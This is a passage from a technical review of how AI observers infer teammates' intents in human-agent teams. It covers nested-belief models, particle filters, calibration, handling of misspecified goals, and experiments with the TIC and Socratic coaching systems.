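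Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example is a game with a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Two players can listen for the tiger, and each independently hears the growl from the correct side with probability 0.85. If either opens a door, the tiger is placed at random again, so each needs to know how confident the other is. Suppose both start out assigning probability 0.5 to the tiger being on the left, both listen, and player 1 hears a growl on the left.

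| Tiger | Player 2's probability for "left" | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.15 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.85 | 0.1275 |

Player 1 now thinks there is a 0.85 probability that the tiger is on the left, and a 0.745 probability that player 2 also thinks it is probably on the left.

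In this calculation, player 2 has beliefs about the tiger but none about player 1. If player 2 also models player 1, the fourth step has to simulate player 2 simulating player 1, and so on without end. Such beliefs are not computable in general, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the nesting at a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the task and treats other people's actions as noise. An agent at any higher level has beliefs about the task and about agents one level below it. It can therefore fail to predict someone who reasons at its own level or higher.

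### The cost of depth

If an agent considers M possible models at each level, planning at level l requires solving about M^l ordinary POMDPs. There are also infinitely many beliefs that a teammate could hold, since any probability between 0 and 1 is possible. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, use samples instead. In their *interactive particle filter*, each particle contains a task state and a model of the other agent, whose beliefs may themselves be a set of particles. An update works as follows:

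1. For each particle, solve the other agent's decision problem and draw one of its best actions.
2. Draw the next task state.
3. Make one copy of the particle for each observation the other agent could have made, and update that agent's beliefs in each copy. At level 2 and above, this means running the whole filter again inside the particle.
4. Weight each copy by the probability of the other agent's observation and of one's own.
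5. Resample to get back to the original number of particles.

In the tiger game, the third operation turns two particles into four, because the other player may hear a growl on either side. Resampling then reduces them back to two.

With N particles at each of l levels, the total number of particles grows as N^l. For K teammates, the filter has to solve up to about (KN)^l models. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz timed a single belief update in the tiger game on a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4.

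| Particles per level | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.15 seconds | 2 minutes 23 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.33 seconds | 11 minutes 41 seconds |

Doubling the number of particles roughly doubles the computing time at level 1 and multiplies it by almost five at level 2. Level 2 also needed considerably more particles for the same accuracy. A current computer would be much faster, but the tiger game has only two task states, compared with about 16,000 in the flood rescue.

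Some versions need less computation. *AutoToM* (2025) samples a single possible state at each level, so extra levels add little computation, but it loses the uncertainty that nested distributions represent. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a fixed hierarchy of strategies, and in one implementation only the probabilities of the levels change during the task. A method in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) models only first-order beliefs, without nesting.

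### When nesting is worth its cost

Deeper reasoning about a partner does not by itself make a team better. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) paired language-model agents that reasoned at depths 0, 1 and 2. An agent at depth 0 ignores its partner's reasoning, and each deeper agent assumes its partner reasons at one level below its own.

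| Task | Depths differ by one | All other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing different options, points out of 75 | 75 | 0 to 22 |
| First grid game, steps (limit 30) | 6 | 23 to 30 |
| Second grid game, steps (limit 30) | 7 to 8 | 30 |
| Overcooked, steps (limit 100) | 44 to 51 | 84 to 100 |

At depth 0, each of the two rescuers goes to the nearer bridge. At depth 1, each goes to the other's bridge. At depth 2, each expects the other to come over and stays at the nearer bridge, so two depth-2 rescuers fail in the same way as two who don't think about each other at all. The rescuers meet only if their depths differ by one.

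Mu and colleagues address this with an agent that estimates its partner's depth. The agent predicts the partner's next action at each of the three depths, and in one version it multiplies a depth's weight by e^(−1), or about 0.37, whenever that depth's prediction is wrong. This is close to filtering a mental state that has three possible values and never changes. It adds little computation to filtering beyond the three predictions themselves. Three depths may also be enough for people. Mu and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely go beyond depth 2, and *EnactToM* (2026) cites experiments in which depth was limited and varied from person to person.

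The case for modelling a teammate's reasoning is strongest when the observer is also a player and its teammate adapts to it. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, argue that an agent must then represent how its partner reasons about it, and that a general-purpose hidden variable gives it no incentive to learn this. To avoid explicit nested updates, they first train several partners to adapt to fixed robot policies, then train the robot with those partners. In a version of Overcooked where two players must settle on one of three recipes without talking, the robot succeeded more often than existing methods, including in a study with 25 people. But its estimate of the partner is a list of numbers inside a neural network, so a coach could not read from it what anyone believes.

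In most cooperative tasks, people can watch each other and correct a wrong guess within a few steps. *EnactToM* describes a theory in which people acting together need to predict and monitor each other and make their own actions easy to coordinate with, but don't need full recursive reasoning. A coach that sees everything needs nested beliefs even less, because it doesn't have to guess what the rescuers will do in response to its guesses. If the firefighter turns round to join the officer, the coach sees the turn, whatever reasoning led to it.

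The coach may still need to know whom each rescuer expects to meet. An officer waiting at bridge 2 for a firefighter who is not coming has a false belief about a teammate, and an estimate of the officer's intent alone would miss it. The officer's own intent and the intent the officer attributes to the firefighter are enough to represent this belief. With four sites, this pair gives 16 mental states per member and 256 terms per step, compared with 16 terms for intents alone. Separate filters stay exact if these expectations change only because of things the coach can see. The pair leaves out how confident the officer is and what the officer thinks the firefighter expects.

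## What actions can reveal, and how a wrong model misleads

An officer waiting at bridge 2 for a firefighter may behave exactly like an officer who has stopped there to rest. Even an exact filter with the right behaviour model cannot tell the two apart while both stand still. Two mental states j and k are *identifiable* from each other if, in at least one task state s that occurs, some action a has a different probability under each:

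π_i(a | s, j) ≠ π_i(a | s, k)

If mental states j and k lead to the same behaviour in every task state, actions can distinguish them only if the two tend to change into other mental states that lead to different behaviour.

Seo and colleagues point out that in Socratic's box task, a player carrying a box is almost always heading for the truck, while a player with empty hands could be heading for any of the three boxes. Suppose Alice has empty hands, all three boxes are to her left, and she steps left with probability 0.8 whichever box she wants. If the observer starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three boxes, multiplying each by 0.8 gives 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. Dividing these by their total, 0.80, gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again, so her step doesn't change the observer's estimate.

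Only the switching rule changes the estimate. If Alice switches with probability 0.1 at each step, and is equally likely to switch to either of the other boxes, the probabilities become 0.475, 0.305 and 0.220 after one step and 0.366, 0.327 and 0.307 after ten. A rule learned from players who usually went to the nearest box next would instead favour that box before Alice had done anything to suggest she was choosing it, so a high probability can come entirely from the model.

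To check how clearly their learned policies expressed each intent, Seo and colleagues simulated each one 1,000 times and counted how often it completed the intended sub-task within 20 steps. The rate was 99.6 percent for the truck and 69 to 75 percent for the boxes. In the flood task, it ranged from 88 percent for the city hall to 38 percent for the campsite, and most failed runs completed no sub-task at all. These rates describe the policies, not the accuracy of the live filter, but a filter can infer little about intent from a policy that wanders.

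Some beliefs affect behaviour much more than others. *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (Pynadath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 73 people from a military school searched buildings with a simulated scout robot. In each of eight missions, participants chose 15 times whether to follow the robot's judgement that a building was safe or dangerous, then answered 43 questions. The researchers predicted each person's answers from those of the people who had made the most similar choices. For the question of whether the robot was capable, these predictions were more accurate than predictions based on everyone's answers for 84 percent of participants. The figure was 68 percent for whether they understood how the robot made decisions, and 65 percent for how far they trusted their own decisions without it. People who made identical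 choices sometimes gave different answers, and no method that uses only the choices can tell those people apart.

Timing also mattered. Most of the robot's errors came after the fifth building. In a version that used only common patterns of choices, the first five choices did not help predict how successful people felt they had been. Using ten choices improved the prediction for 68 percent of participants.

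### How evidence adds up

The *log likelihood ratio* of an action measures how strongly it favours j over k:

log [π_i(a | s, j) / π_i(a | s, k)]

An action's log likelihood ratio is the amount it adds to the log odds, such as the 0.98 for each step towards bridge 1 in the earlier example. An action that is equally likely under both states adds nothing. If the target never changes, the observer's log odds are the starting log odds plus the sum of the log likelihood ratios of the observed actions.

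When j is the true state, the average log-likelihood ratio per step is the relative entropy between the two action distributions. Going from even odds to a probability of 0.95 takes a total of ln 19, or about 2.94, so dividing 2.94 by the average gives roughly the number of steps the observer has to watch.

| Probability of a step towards bridge 1, if the target is bridge 1 or bridge 2 | Average ratio per step when the target is bridge 1 | Approximate steps to reach 0.95 |
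|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 2.65 | 1 |
| 0.8 or 0.3 | 0.53 | 6 |
| 0.55 or 0.45 | 0.02 | 147 |
| 0.5 or 0.5 | 0 | Never |

The targets in the third row are identifiable, but a flood rescue lasts only 30 steps.

For two targets that switch with probability H, *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* gives the exact value to which the old log odds L shrink before the next step:

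L + log[(1 − H)/H + e^(−L)] − log[(1 − H)/H + e^L]

With L = 0.98 and H = 0.1, this is 0.76, which corresponds to the probability of 0.682 after one step in the earlier bridge table.

### Prompting people to reveal their intent

A robot teammate does not have to wait for an informative situation. Ghose and colleagues, whose robot infers which dish a person is cooking, try to bring about *critical decision points*, where different goals call for different next actions. They measure the disagreement by

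M(s) = Σ_{g < g'} D(π_g, π_g')

Here π_g is the average policy for goal g in state s, the sum runs over all pairs of goals, and D is a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. A state is a critical decision point if M(s) exceeds a chosen threshold. In the cooking task, M also depends on what has happened so far.

In a corridor where Alice steps left with the same probability for all three boxes, M = 0. Suppose she then reaches a junction where each box lies in a different direction, and she takes the correct direction with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.05. If D is half the sum of the absolute differences in these probabilities, it is 0.85 for each of the three pairs of boxes, so M = 2.55.

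The robot chooses each action as follows:

1. It builds a tree of possible futures, alternating its own actions with the cook's. The tree is four actions deep and includes only the five most likely actions at each point.
2. It scores each future by how many recipes the actions would suit and by how much they would change the probabilities of the dishes.
3. It takes the first action of the best future, watches the cook's response, updates the probabilities and plans again.

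Suppose the ingredients on the table suit both a salad and a stew. The robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients and puts nothing in the pan or bowl. The cook then has to add the kale to one or the other, which reveals the dish. This works partly because nobody can repeat an action or wait, so as the robot does the jobs common to both dishes, the cook is left with jobs specific to one.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method on 30 recipes with simulated cooks. A meal took 18.7 steps on average when the robot always helped correctly. Their method added 0.70 steps, while a robot that acted to gain as much information as possible added 7.02. A version that ignored the history of the interaction added 9.46, and a Bayesian method that did not steer the cook towards critical decision points added 11.0. The robot usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last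 wrong guess around the middle.

The tests with a physical robot had no independent participants. One of the researchers cooked with it in two case studies, where the new method added one step in the first and three in the second, compared with seven to ten for the alternatives. In a hide-and-seek game, the robot showed itself to make the hider flee towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight to see where the hider went next. When a researcher steered the hider, the robot caught it in 27 steps on average, 24 fewer than a robot that only tried to get closer. The simulated cooks followed known recipes without mistakes or changes of mind, so it is unclear how well the method would work with ordinary people.

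People may also provide the missing evidence themselves. In *HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026), five people directed a small robotic airship to one of eight places by pushing it or speaking to it. All five said they first pushed it in roughly the right direction and then used a voice command to distinguish between neighbouring goals. With both kinds of signal, the airship identified the goal within five interactions in 86 percent of trials, compared with 63 percent for voice alone.

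A coach outside the team cannot fetch ingredients or block a road, so it usually has to ask. Asking takes time and attention, and it can change the intent it is meant to reveal. Suppose a question takes one time step and always gets a true answer, while acting on a wrong estimate loses five. If the observer gives its best guess a probability of 0.9, not asking loses 0.5 steps on average, so it should not ask. At 0.7, not asking loses 1.5 steps, so it should. Seo and colleagues set the penalty for interrupting at one step in the box task and zero in the flood task, where they reasoned that small delays were justified if they helped the rescue. Neither figure includes annoyance or the risk that people stop listening.

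### When the true intent is missing from the list

Suppose the firefighter is walking east to the campsite, but the observer's list of possible goals contains only the two bridges. Someone heading for bridge 1 would step east with probability 0.10, and someone heading for bridge 2 with probability 0.02. A step east is unlikely in both cases, but five times as likely for bridge 1. Starting from even odds, and with no switching between goals, the filter gives bridge 1 a probability of 0.992 after three steps east.

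*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) explains that such a method compares hypotheses without checking whether any of them is correct. Normalising hides a poor fit by every hypothesis because it keeps only their relative fit, but the totals before normalisation still show it. Here, the model gives every step a probability of about 0.1 or less, while a firefighter who was heading for a bridge would mostly take steps with a high probability under the model.

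One remedy is to add an "other" state in which all actions are equally likely. In the table, this state starts with a probability of 0.05 and gives each of four directions a probability of 0.25.

| Steps east | Bridge 1, without "other" | Bridge 1, with "other" | "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.962 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

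Bobu and colleagues use a more gradual version for a robot arm that learns from people's demonstrations and corrections. In one example, a person pushes the arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's list of possible preferences does not include distance from the table. The method estimates the softmax parameter β together with the preference. When β = 0, all actions are equally likely, as in the "other" state, so a low β for every preference suggests that none of them explains the push. The robot can then give the push less weight when learning. The group's earlier version, in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), reduced unintended learning in a study with people and a physical arm.

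Neither remedy can detect a missing intent that resembles a listed one. If the campsite lay on the road to bridge 1, the firefighter's steps would fit bridge 1 well until the firefighter stopped at the campsite. Bobu and colleagues point out that longer and more flexible lists make this worse, because some entry will nearly always explain a single action and the robot may treat the remaining mismatch as noise. A low β or a high probability of "other" also doesn't show what the person wants, since the firefighter may have an unlisted goal or may be lost.

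### Adding goals during the task

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, go further and revise the list as the task goes on. Their system helps a person steer a robot arm with a joystick. It is a particle filter in which each particle is a possible goal, such as opening the oven:

1. A large language model receives a description of the scene and a list of the goals the person has completed or rejected. Parallel calls to the model each propose what the person might do next.
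2. The system merges proposals with the same meaning. It stops when 1 − f/n reaches 0.95, where n is the number of proposals so far and f is the number of goals proposed only once. A goal's starting weight is proportional to how often the model proposed it.
3. As the person moves the joystick, the system increases the weight of goals for which the robot would move in a similar direction. No weight can exceed 0.95.
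4. If the joystick points more than 90 degrees away from the robot's motion for every goal, the robot stops helping. The language model takes this into account in its next proposals.

The robot helps only when a goal has a weight above 0.8, and then its command makes up just a tenth of the movement, so the person can easily override it.

Twelve people tried Fu and colleagues' system, direct control and two other assistants. In two scenes where the robot already had suitable skills, the system succeeded more often and took less time than the other assistants. In a third scene, it started with no skills and learned from the person's corrections. By the third attempt everyone succeeded, compared with about 67 percent for an assistant that participants told their goal aloud. Success and total time were similar to direct control, but people spent less time using the joystick. Eleven of the twelve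 preferred the new system. Participants complained that one of the alternatives kept interrupting them with wrong guesses, a problem that can't be detected by measuring inference accuracy alone.

The method is weak at finding missing goals because its stopping rule tends to drop goals that the language model proposed only once, and an unusual plan is likely to be one of these. An observer that adds a goal also needs action probabilities for it. Fu and colleagues have the language model write code for the robot's movements, and when the robot doesn't know how to help, they assume a straight line to the object. A rescue coach that adds a new destination could use a route planner to calculate how well the firefighter's earlier steps fit it, so that the new goal doesn't start without any evidence.

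### Action probabilities that are too extreme

A filter can be overconfident even when its candidate intents include the true one. Suppose Alice has two actions and two boxes, and the right action for each box has a value one unit higher than the other action. Each action then has a log likelihood ratio of β in favour of the box it suits. If the observer assumes β = 3 but Alice's behaviour fits β = 1, she takes the wrong action 27 percent of the time, rather than the 5 percent the observer expects. If both boxes start out equally likely, a single wrong action leads the observer to give the wrong box a probability of 0.95, when it should be 0.73.

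The observer can learn β from recordings or estimate it during the task. But β describes random errors, and many human errors are systematic. A rescuer who believes a cleared campsite is still occupied will keep heading there, just as the ToMCAT player repeatedly used victim markers for rubble. A lower β makes the filter slower to reach the wrong conclusion from such behaviour. Adding a hidden variable for the false belief could explain the behaviour.

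Related errors cause a similar problem. Suppose the firefighter misreads a sign and walks ten steps along the road to bridge 1. The firefighter made only one mistake, but the filter treats the steps as ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a log likelihood ratio of 0.98. The probability of bridge 1 rises to 0.99995 instead of 0.73. A *tempered likelihood* reduces the weight of each action by raising its probability to a power λ between 0 and 1:

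F(t, j) ∝ Σ_k F(t−1, k) × π_i(a_i | s, k)^λ × T_i(j | k, s, a, s')

With λ = 0.1, the ten steps count as one. Koley and colleagues similarly set a fixed limit on the total influence of the many positions that motion sensors record in the five seconds after a push. The right λ depends on how closely the actions are related, and a value that is too low discards real evidence. If the mental state is fixed and all its values start out equally likely, tempering doesn't change their ranking, so it makes a wrong answer less confident without correcting it.

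The most extreme action probability is zero. If the model says that someone heading for bridge 1 never turns south, a single wrong turn eliminates bridge 1, and a filter that does not allow switching can never bring it back. The observer can prevent this by mixing a small amount of random behaviour into the policy:

π'(a | s, x) = (1 − ε) π(a | s, x) + ε / |A|

Here |A| is the number of possible actions. With six actions and ε = 0.06, no action has a probability below 0.01. If the wrong turn had a probability of 0.9 under bridge 2, it shifts the log odds by about 4.5, and reversing that takes five ordinary steps towards bridge 1. With ε = 0.006, it takes seven steps. A larger ε helps the filter recover sooner but weakens the evidence from actions that really rule out an intent.

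A particle filter needs a further safeguard, because it can lose every particle for a goal even when no probability is zero. Koley and colleagues keep a minimum number of particles for each goal, so that one misleading push cannot eliminate the correct goal.

### A switching rate that is too low

People seem to allow for switches when they weigh evidence. In *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal*, participants judged a source that sometimes switched, and 76.7 percent of them did better than a calculation that added up the evidence without discounting any.

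An observer that assumes too low a rate can learn a better one. *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* estimates the rate each person assumes by finding the value that best fits their predictions. For a team member, the observer can compare how probable the recorded actions are under different rates. For two steps towards bridge 1 followed by two towards bridge 2, that probability is 0.035 with H = 0, 0.049 with H = 0.1 and 0.062 with H = 0.3. The highest of the three rates fits best, but four steps are far too few to establish the true rate. Even with more data, one average rate would not capture the reasons people switch, such as finding a site empty.

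Another option is to detect the switch directly. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a cooking robot a library of ways to make each dish. The robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions that could belong to the current dish. When none of them fits any known way of making a dish, as when someone making a salad picks up chocolate, the robot infers that the person has changed their mind. It then looks for earlier actions that are still useful, first dropping those that suit the fewest recipes. This method needs no switching rate, but the robot will not detect a change while the actions still fit the old dish, and it may mistake a simple error for a new goal.

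### Checking calibration

An observer is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. For instance, when it gives an intent a probability of 0.8, that intent should be correct about 80 percent of the time. The *expected calibration error* is computed by grouping estimates with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

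Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, measured the calibration of a model that uses camera images to infer which of five tasks a person is doing with a robot arm. The model was underconfident, with a calibration error of 39.67 percent. Dividing the log-likelihoods by 0.156, a constant fitted on separate recordings, reduced the error to 7.62 percent and left accuracy at 79.19 percent. This division strengthens each piece of evidence, whereas tempering with a λ below 1 weakens it.

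Du and colleagues then passed the calibrated estimates through a forward filter with a 0.9 probability of staying with the same task. Wrong switches between tasks fell from 3.84 to 1.05 percent and accuracy hardly changed, but the calibration error rose to 17.31 percent because the filter was now overconfident. This is probably because successive images are similar, so the model tends to repeat its mistakes and the filter treats each mistake as new evidence. They suggest calibrating the filter's output as well as its inputs. They also note that the fixed switching rate can delay the response to a real change of intent.

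Calibration checks need recordings in which the true intent is known, and the results may not carry over to new teams or unusual situations. A well-calibrated observer can also be useless. If players choose each of three boxes equally often, an observer that always gives each box a probability of 1/3 is perfectly calibrated but never detects which box a player has chosen.

A coach's estimate of the probability that two rescuers are misaligned needs to be checked separately. Even if the filter for each rescuer is calibrated, the estimate for the pair can be wrong, as in the phone call example.

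## From estimate to intervention, and what the experiments show

A coach with a good estimate of each member's intent still has to decide whether to interrupt. Stopping the team takes time, and two people heading for different boxes may notice the problem and fix it themselves. To account for this, TIC, the coaching system for the flood task, compares the reward the team can expect with and without advice.

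### Scoring a combination of intents

Let x = (x_1, ..., x_n) be a combination of mental states, one for each member. Seo and colleagues score it by the total reward the team can expect from the current task state s onwards:

g(x | s) = E[r_1 + d r_2 + d² r_3 + ...]

Here r_1 is the reward at the next step, r_2 is the reward at the step after that, and d is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expectation comes from the learned model of how these members act and how their intents change, so the score allows for the chance that they will sort out a disagreement without help.

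Let x* be the combination with the highest score in state s. The gain from advice is g(x* | s) − g(x | s), and TIC recommends x* if

g(x* | s) − g(x | s) > c + δ

where c is the cost of an interruption and δ is an extra margin that the designers can adjust. A larger δ means fewer interruptions.

The following example uses invented scores for one moment in Movers, with c = 1 and δ = 5, so the gain must be more than 6.

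| What Alice and Rob intend | Expected final score | Gain from advice | Does TIC speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want box A | 95 | 0 | No |
| Both want box B | 92 | 3 | No |
| Both want box C | 90 | 5 | No |
| They want different boxes | 84 | 11 | Yes |

Box A is the best choice here, but it is not worth interrupting a pair who have agreed on box B. In the flood rescue, a sensible division of labour is also acceptable under the same score. *Are you with me?* (2026), a framework for detecting misalignment in team dialogue, similarly starts from the hypothesis that some misalignments do more harm than others.

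Seo and colleagues also describe a simpler rule, in which an expert lists the compatible combinations for each situation and the coach speaks when the team's combination is not on the list. This works for Movers, where the members should always want the same box. In most tasks there are too many situations to list by hand.

Scoring requires some of the computation that separate filters avoid, because g must be calculated for every combination of intents in every task state. The flood task has about 16,000 task states and 16 combinations of intents, so g has about 256,000 values, which a computer can calculate before the task begins. However, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team.

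The recommended combination x* depends on the task state and the behaviour model, not on the estimated intents. In TIC, the filter only determines *when* the coach speaks. A wrong estimate can cause an unnecessary interruption or a missed one, but it doesn't change the advice. This matters for interpreting the experiments, because a team may benefit from good advice even if the coach was wrong about what its members intended.

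### One best guess or the whole distribution

The rule above needs a single combination x, but the filter produces probabilities. TIC's simplest strategy uses each member's most probable intent. Suppose the observer assigns a probability of 0.4 to Alice wanting box A and 0.3 to her wanting each of the other two, and assigns the same probabilities to Rob. The best guess is that both want box A, so the pair looks aligned and the coach says nothing.

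If the estimates for the two team members are independent, the probability that they want the same box is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34, so the probability that they are misaligned is 0.66. The best guess is the most probable single combination, but its probability is only 0.16.

In this task, relying on best guesses makes the coach miss likely misalignments but never report one that is less likely than not. When the most probable boxes differ, independent estimates always give a probability of at least 0.5 that the two members want different boxes.

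Seo and colleagues propose two strategies that use the probabilities. Under the *confidence-based* strategy, the coach intervenes only if the best guess is misaligned and its probability exceeds a threshold θ. This prevents some unnecessary interruptions, but it cannot catch the misalignment in the example, because the best guess there is still aligned. It can also suppress justified warnings. Suppose Alice wants box A with probability 0.6, Rob wants box B with probability 0.6, and the other boxes have probability 0.2 each. The best guess then has a probability of only 0.36, so with θ = 0.5 the coach stays silent, although the pair is misaligned with probability 0.72.

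Under the *expectation-based* strategy, the coach adds up the probabilities of all combinations that would justify speaking, and speaks if the total is above 0.5. In the first example, only the combinations with different boxes justify speaking. Their total is 0.66, so the coach intervenes.

Once a combination has passed the threshold, this strategy ignores how large the loss would be. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability of a misalignment that would waste 20 steps, and otherwise nothing is wrong. The coach stays silent because 0.4 is below 0.5, yet advice would save 8 steps on average, more than the 6 required. A coach could avoid this by averaging the gain over the whole distribution and comparing the average with c + δ, but Seo and colleagues did not test that version.

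### Updating the estimate after advice

Once the coach has spoken, the old estimate is out of date because the members may have changed their intents in response. Seo and colleagues assume that each member accepts a recommendation with probability p_a. The estimate at that moment becomes

F'(x_i) = (1 − p_a) × F(x_i) + p_a × [x_i is the recommended state]

The square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. At the end of the four-step example, the observer gave a probability of 0.28 that the firefighter was heading for bridge 1. If it then recommends bridge 1, with p_a = 0.9, that probability rises to 0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9 = 0.928, and the probability of bridge 2 falls from 0.72 to 0.072. The ordinary forward update continues from these values.

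Whenever p_a is above 0.5, this change immediately makes the recommended intent the best guess, and the coach waits for evidence that the firefighter has ignored the advice. Otherwise, the coach would probably repeat itself at the next step, before the firefighter had time to turn round.

That evidence can arrive quickly. With the step probabilities and the switching rate of 0.1 from the earlier example, one step towards bridge 2 lowers the probability of bridge 1 from 0.928 to 0.79. A second step lowers it to 0.43, so the coach again considers bridge 2 more likely. If the coach had assumed p_a = 1, it would have needed three steps, and if it had also assumed that the target never changes, no number of steps would have been enough.

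The gain calculation does not account for refusals. If both rescuers are heading for bridge 2 and the coach recommends bridge 1 to both, each accepts or refuses independently. With p_a = 0.9, the probability that exactly one accepts is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the advice then splits a team that was aligned. A more careful rule would average the team's expected reward over all possible responses.

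### TIC's simulations

Seo and colleagues tested TIC on simulated teams in four tasks. These were Movers, Flood, a version of Cleanup in which each player sees only part of the map, and *Blackout*, a rescue task for a police officer, a firefighter and an emergency medical technician. The Blackout team has 15 steps to help one person at a campsite, two in a city hall and two in a mall. One member can handle the campsite alone, but the other two sites each need at least two members working together.

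For each task, the researchers generated 500 runs for training and 100 for testing the intent estimates. They measured accuracy as the share of time steps at which a member's most probable intent was the true one. Accuracy was above 80 percent in Movers and Flood and about 60 percent in Cleanup and Blackout. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time in Movers and Flood and 20 percent in Cleanup. The forward filter made these estimates live, whereas the BTIL results are for estimates made in hindsight.

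Seo and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy in Cleanup and Blackout to a shortage of training data. Cleanup has about 135,000 task states, compared with about 40,000 in Movers, so the recordings cover a smaller share of them. Blackout has about 74,000 states, and its 500 runs are so short that they contain only about 7,500 steps, or 0.1 steps per state. Movers, with runs of about 95 steps, has 1.2 steps per state, and Flood has up to 0.9.

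Accuracy also rose with more recordings and more labels, which supports this explanation. But short runs could also lower accuracy because the filter has little evidence during the first few steps, and those steps make up a larger share of a 15-step task. Reporting accuracy for each time step would show how much of the difference comes from this.

The researchers tested the interventions using models learned from the 500 runs, 30 percent of which were labelled, and ran 100 trials for each combination of task and strategy. They compared TIC with a team that received no advice and with one that followed an optimal central plan at every step. The central plan earned the highest task reward but required constant instructions. When δ was set suitably, TIC improved the team's reward in all four tasks with relatively few interruptions.

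In Movers, the learned score g worked as well as or better than a hand-written rule for which intents are compatible. Neither the strategies that used best guesses nor those that used probabilities were clearly better. The results did not improve or worsen steadily as δ and θ changed. Seo and colleagues recommend simulating each team with its learned model and choosing the strategy and thresholds that work best in the simulation.

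Two features of these trials favoured TIC. The simulated members always accepted its advice (p_a = 1), so the trials did not test how it performs when members refuse advice. The comparison also had no coach that gave the same recommendations at random or at fixed intervals. The trials therefore show that the whole system helps these simulated teams, but not how much of the benefit comes from estimating intents.

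### Socratic with human players

Socratic builds on TIC for teams with human members. In the training study, 40 people each played four games of Movers and four of Flood with a robot teammate, which produced 160 recordings per task. They reported their destinations while playing. After each game they watched a replay and corrected their reports, which should reduce delays and mistakes in the labels. Seo and colleagues used 30 percent of the labels to train the behaviour model.

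They then recruited new players for a randomised trial and analysed 30 who received coaching and 30 who did not. After a practice game, everyone played three test games of each task. When Socratic calculated that the benefit of advice outweighed its drawbacks, it paused the game, suggested that the teamwork could be improved, and marked the recommended destination with a red circle. Players had to press "Confirm" to continue but could ignore the advice. Socratic assumed p_a = 0.9.

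The researchers chose δ by simulating games with the learned model. They set it to 5 time steps in Movers and 0.1 rescued people in Flood. The Movers scores below already include a one-point deduction for each interruption. The numbers after ± are standard deviations.

| Task | Score with coaching | Score without coaching | Average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | 90.8 ± 8.4 | 78.6 ± 21.7 | 3.9 |
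| Flood | 6.1 ± 1.5 | 5.3 ± 1.7 | 2.3 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001 in Movers and p < 0.01 in Flood). If the intervention figures are averages per game, coached pairs finished Movers at about step 55 and uncoached pairs at about step 71. The coached scores also varied much less, which suggests that coaching mainly prevented very slow games. In Flood, seven people need rescuing, so coached teams left about one behind on average and uncoached teams left nearly two.

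Players gave the coach an average rating of 3.81 out of 5 in Movers and 3.28 in Flood. Timing in Flood was the only item for which positive answers did not outnumber negative ones. One player complained that late advice had wasted several moves. A filter that needs a few actions to distinguish two destinations will sometimes cause such delays. Coached players scored better than uncoached players but did not rate the team's fluency significantly higher.

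### What could explain the better scores

The trial is good evidence that Socratic as a whole helped these players, but much weaker evidence that its estimates of their intents were right.

Seo and colleagues do not report how often the live estimates were correct. The success rates given earlier, which average 79 percent in Movers and 58 percent in Flood, are for the learned policies. The researchers did not ask players for their destinations during the main trial, so they had nothing to compare the estimates with. This was reasonable, because reporting a destination might have changed how people played. But they could have measured the accuracy of a live filter using labels from the first study that they had not used for training.

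The better scores could also come from the advice alone. The control group received no suggestions, while the coached group learned which destination would be best for the team. That information was valuable whatever the players had intended, because they saw only part of the map and the coach saw all of it. Movers has three boxes and Socratic intervened about four times, so a coach that named the next box after each delivery, without using a filter, would intervene about as often and might do as well. The pause could also have helped by giving players time to think.

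A fairer comparison would give a second group the same kind of advice at times unrelated to their own intents. For example, each player in that group could receive advice at the moments when Socratic had interrupted someone else. If Socratic's group still scored higher, the timing would explain the difference. A third group could see the pause without a recommendation.

Each human also played with a robot whose policy and switching rule the researchers had written, so only one member's behaviour had to be learned from human data. The trial did not test whether the system could track two people who were both changing their minds and reacting to each other. Two humans may share habits or use signals that the system cannot detect, and separate filters can fail under these conditions.

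### PSI-Coach and human coaches

*PSI-Coach*, developed by the US company Charles River Analytics, monitors teams of three people, who search a building in Minecraft as a scout, a medic and an engineer. The company evaluated the system itself in *AI Inference of Team Effectiveness for Training and Operations* (Hyland, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The work was part of ASIST, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA on AI that can advise human teams.

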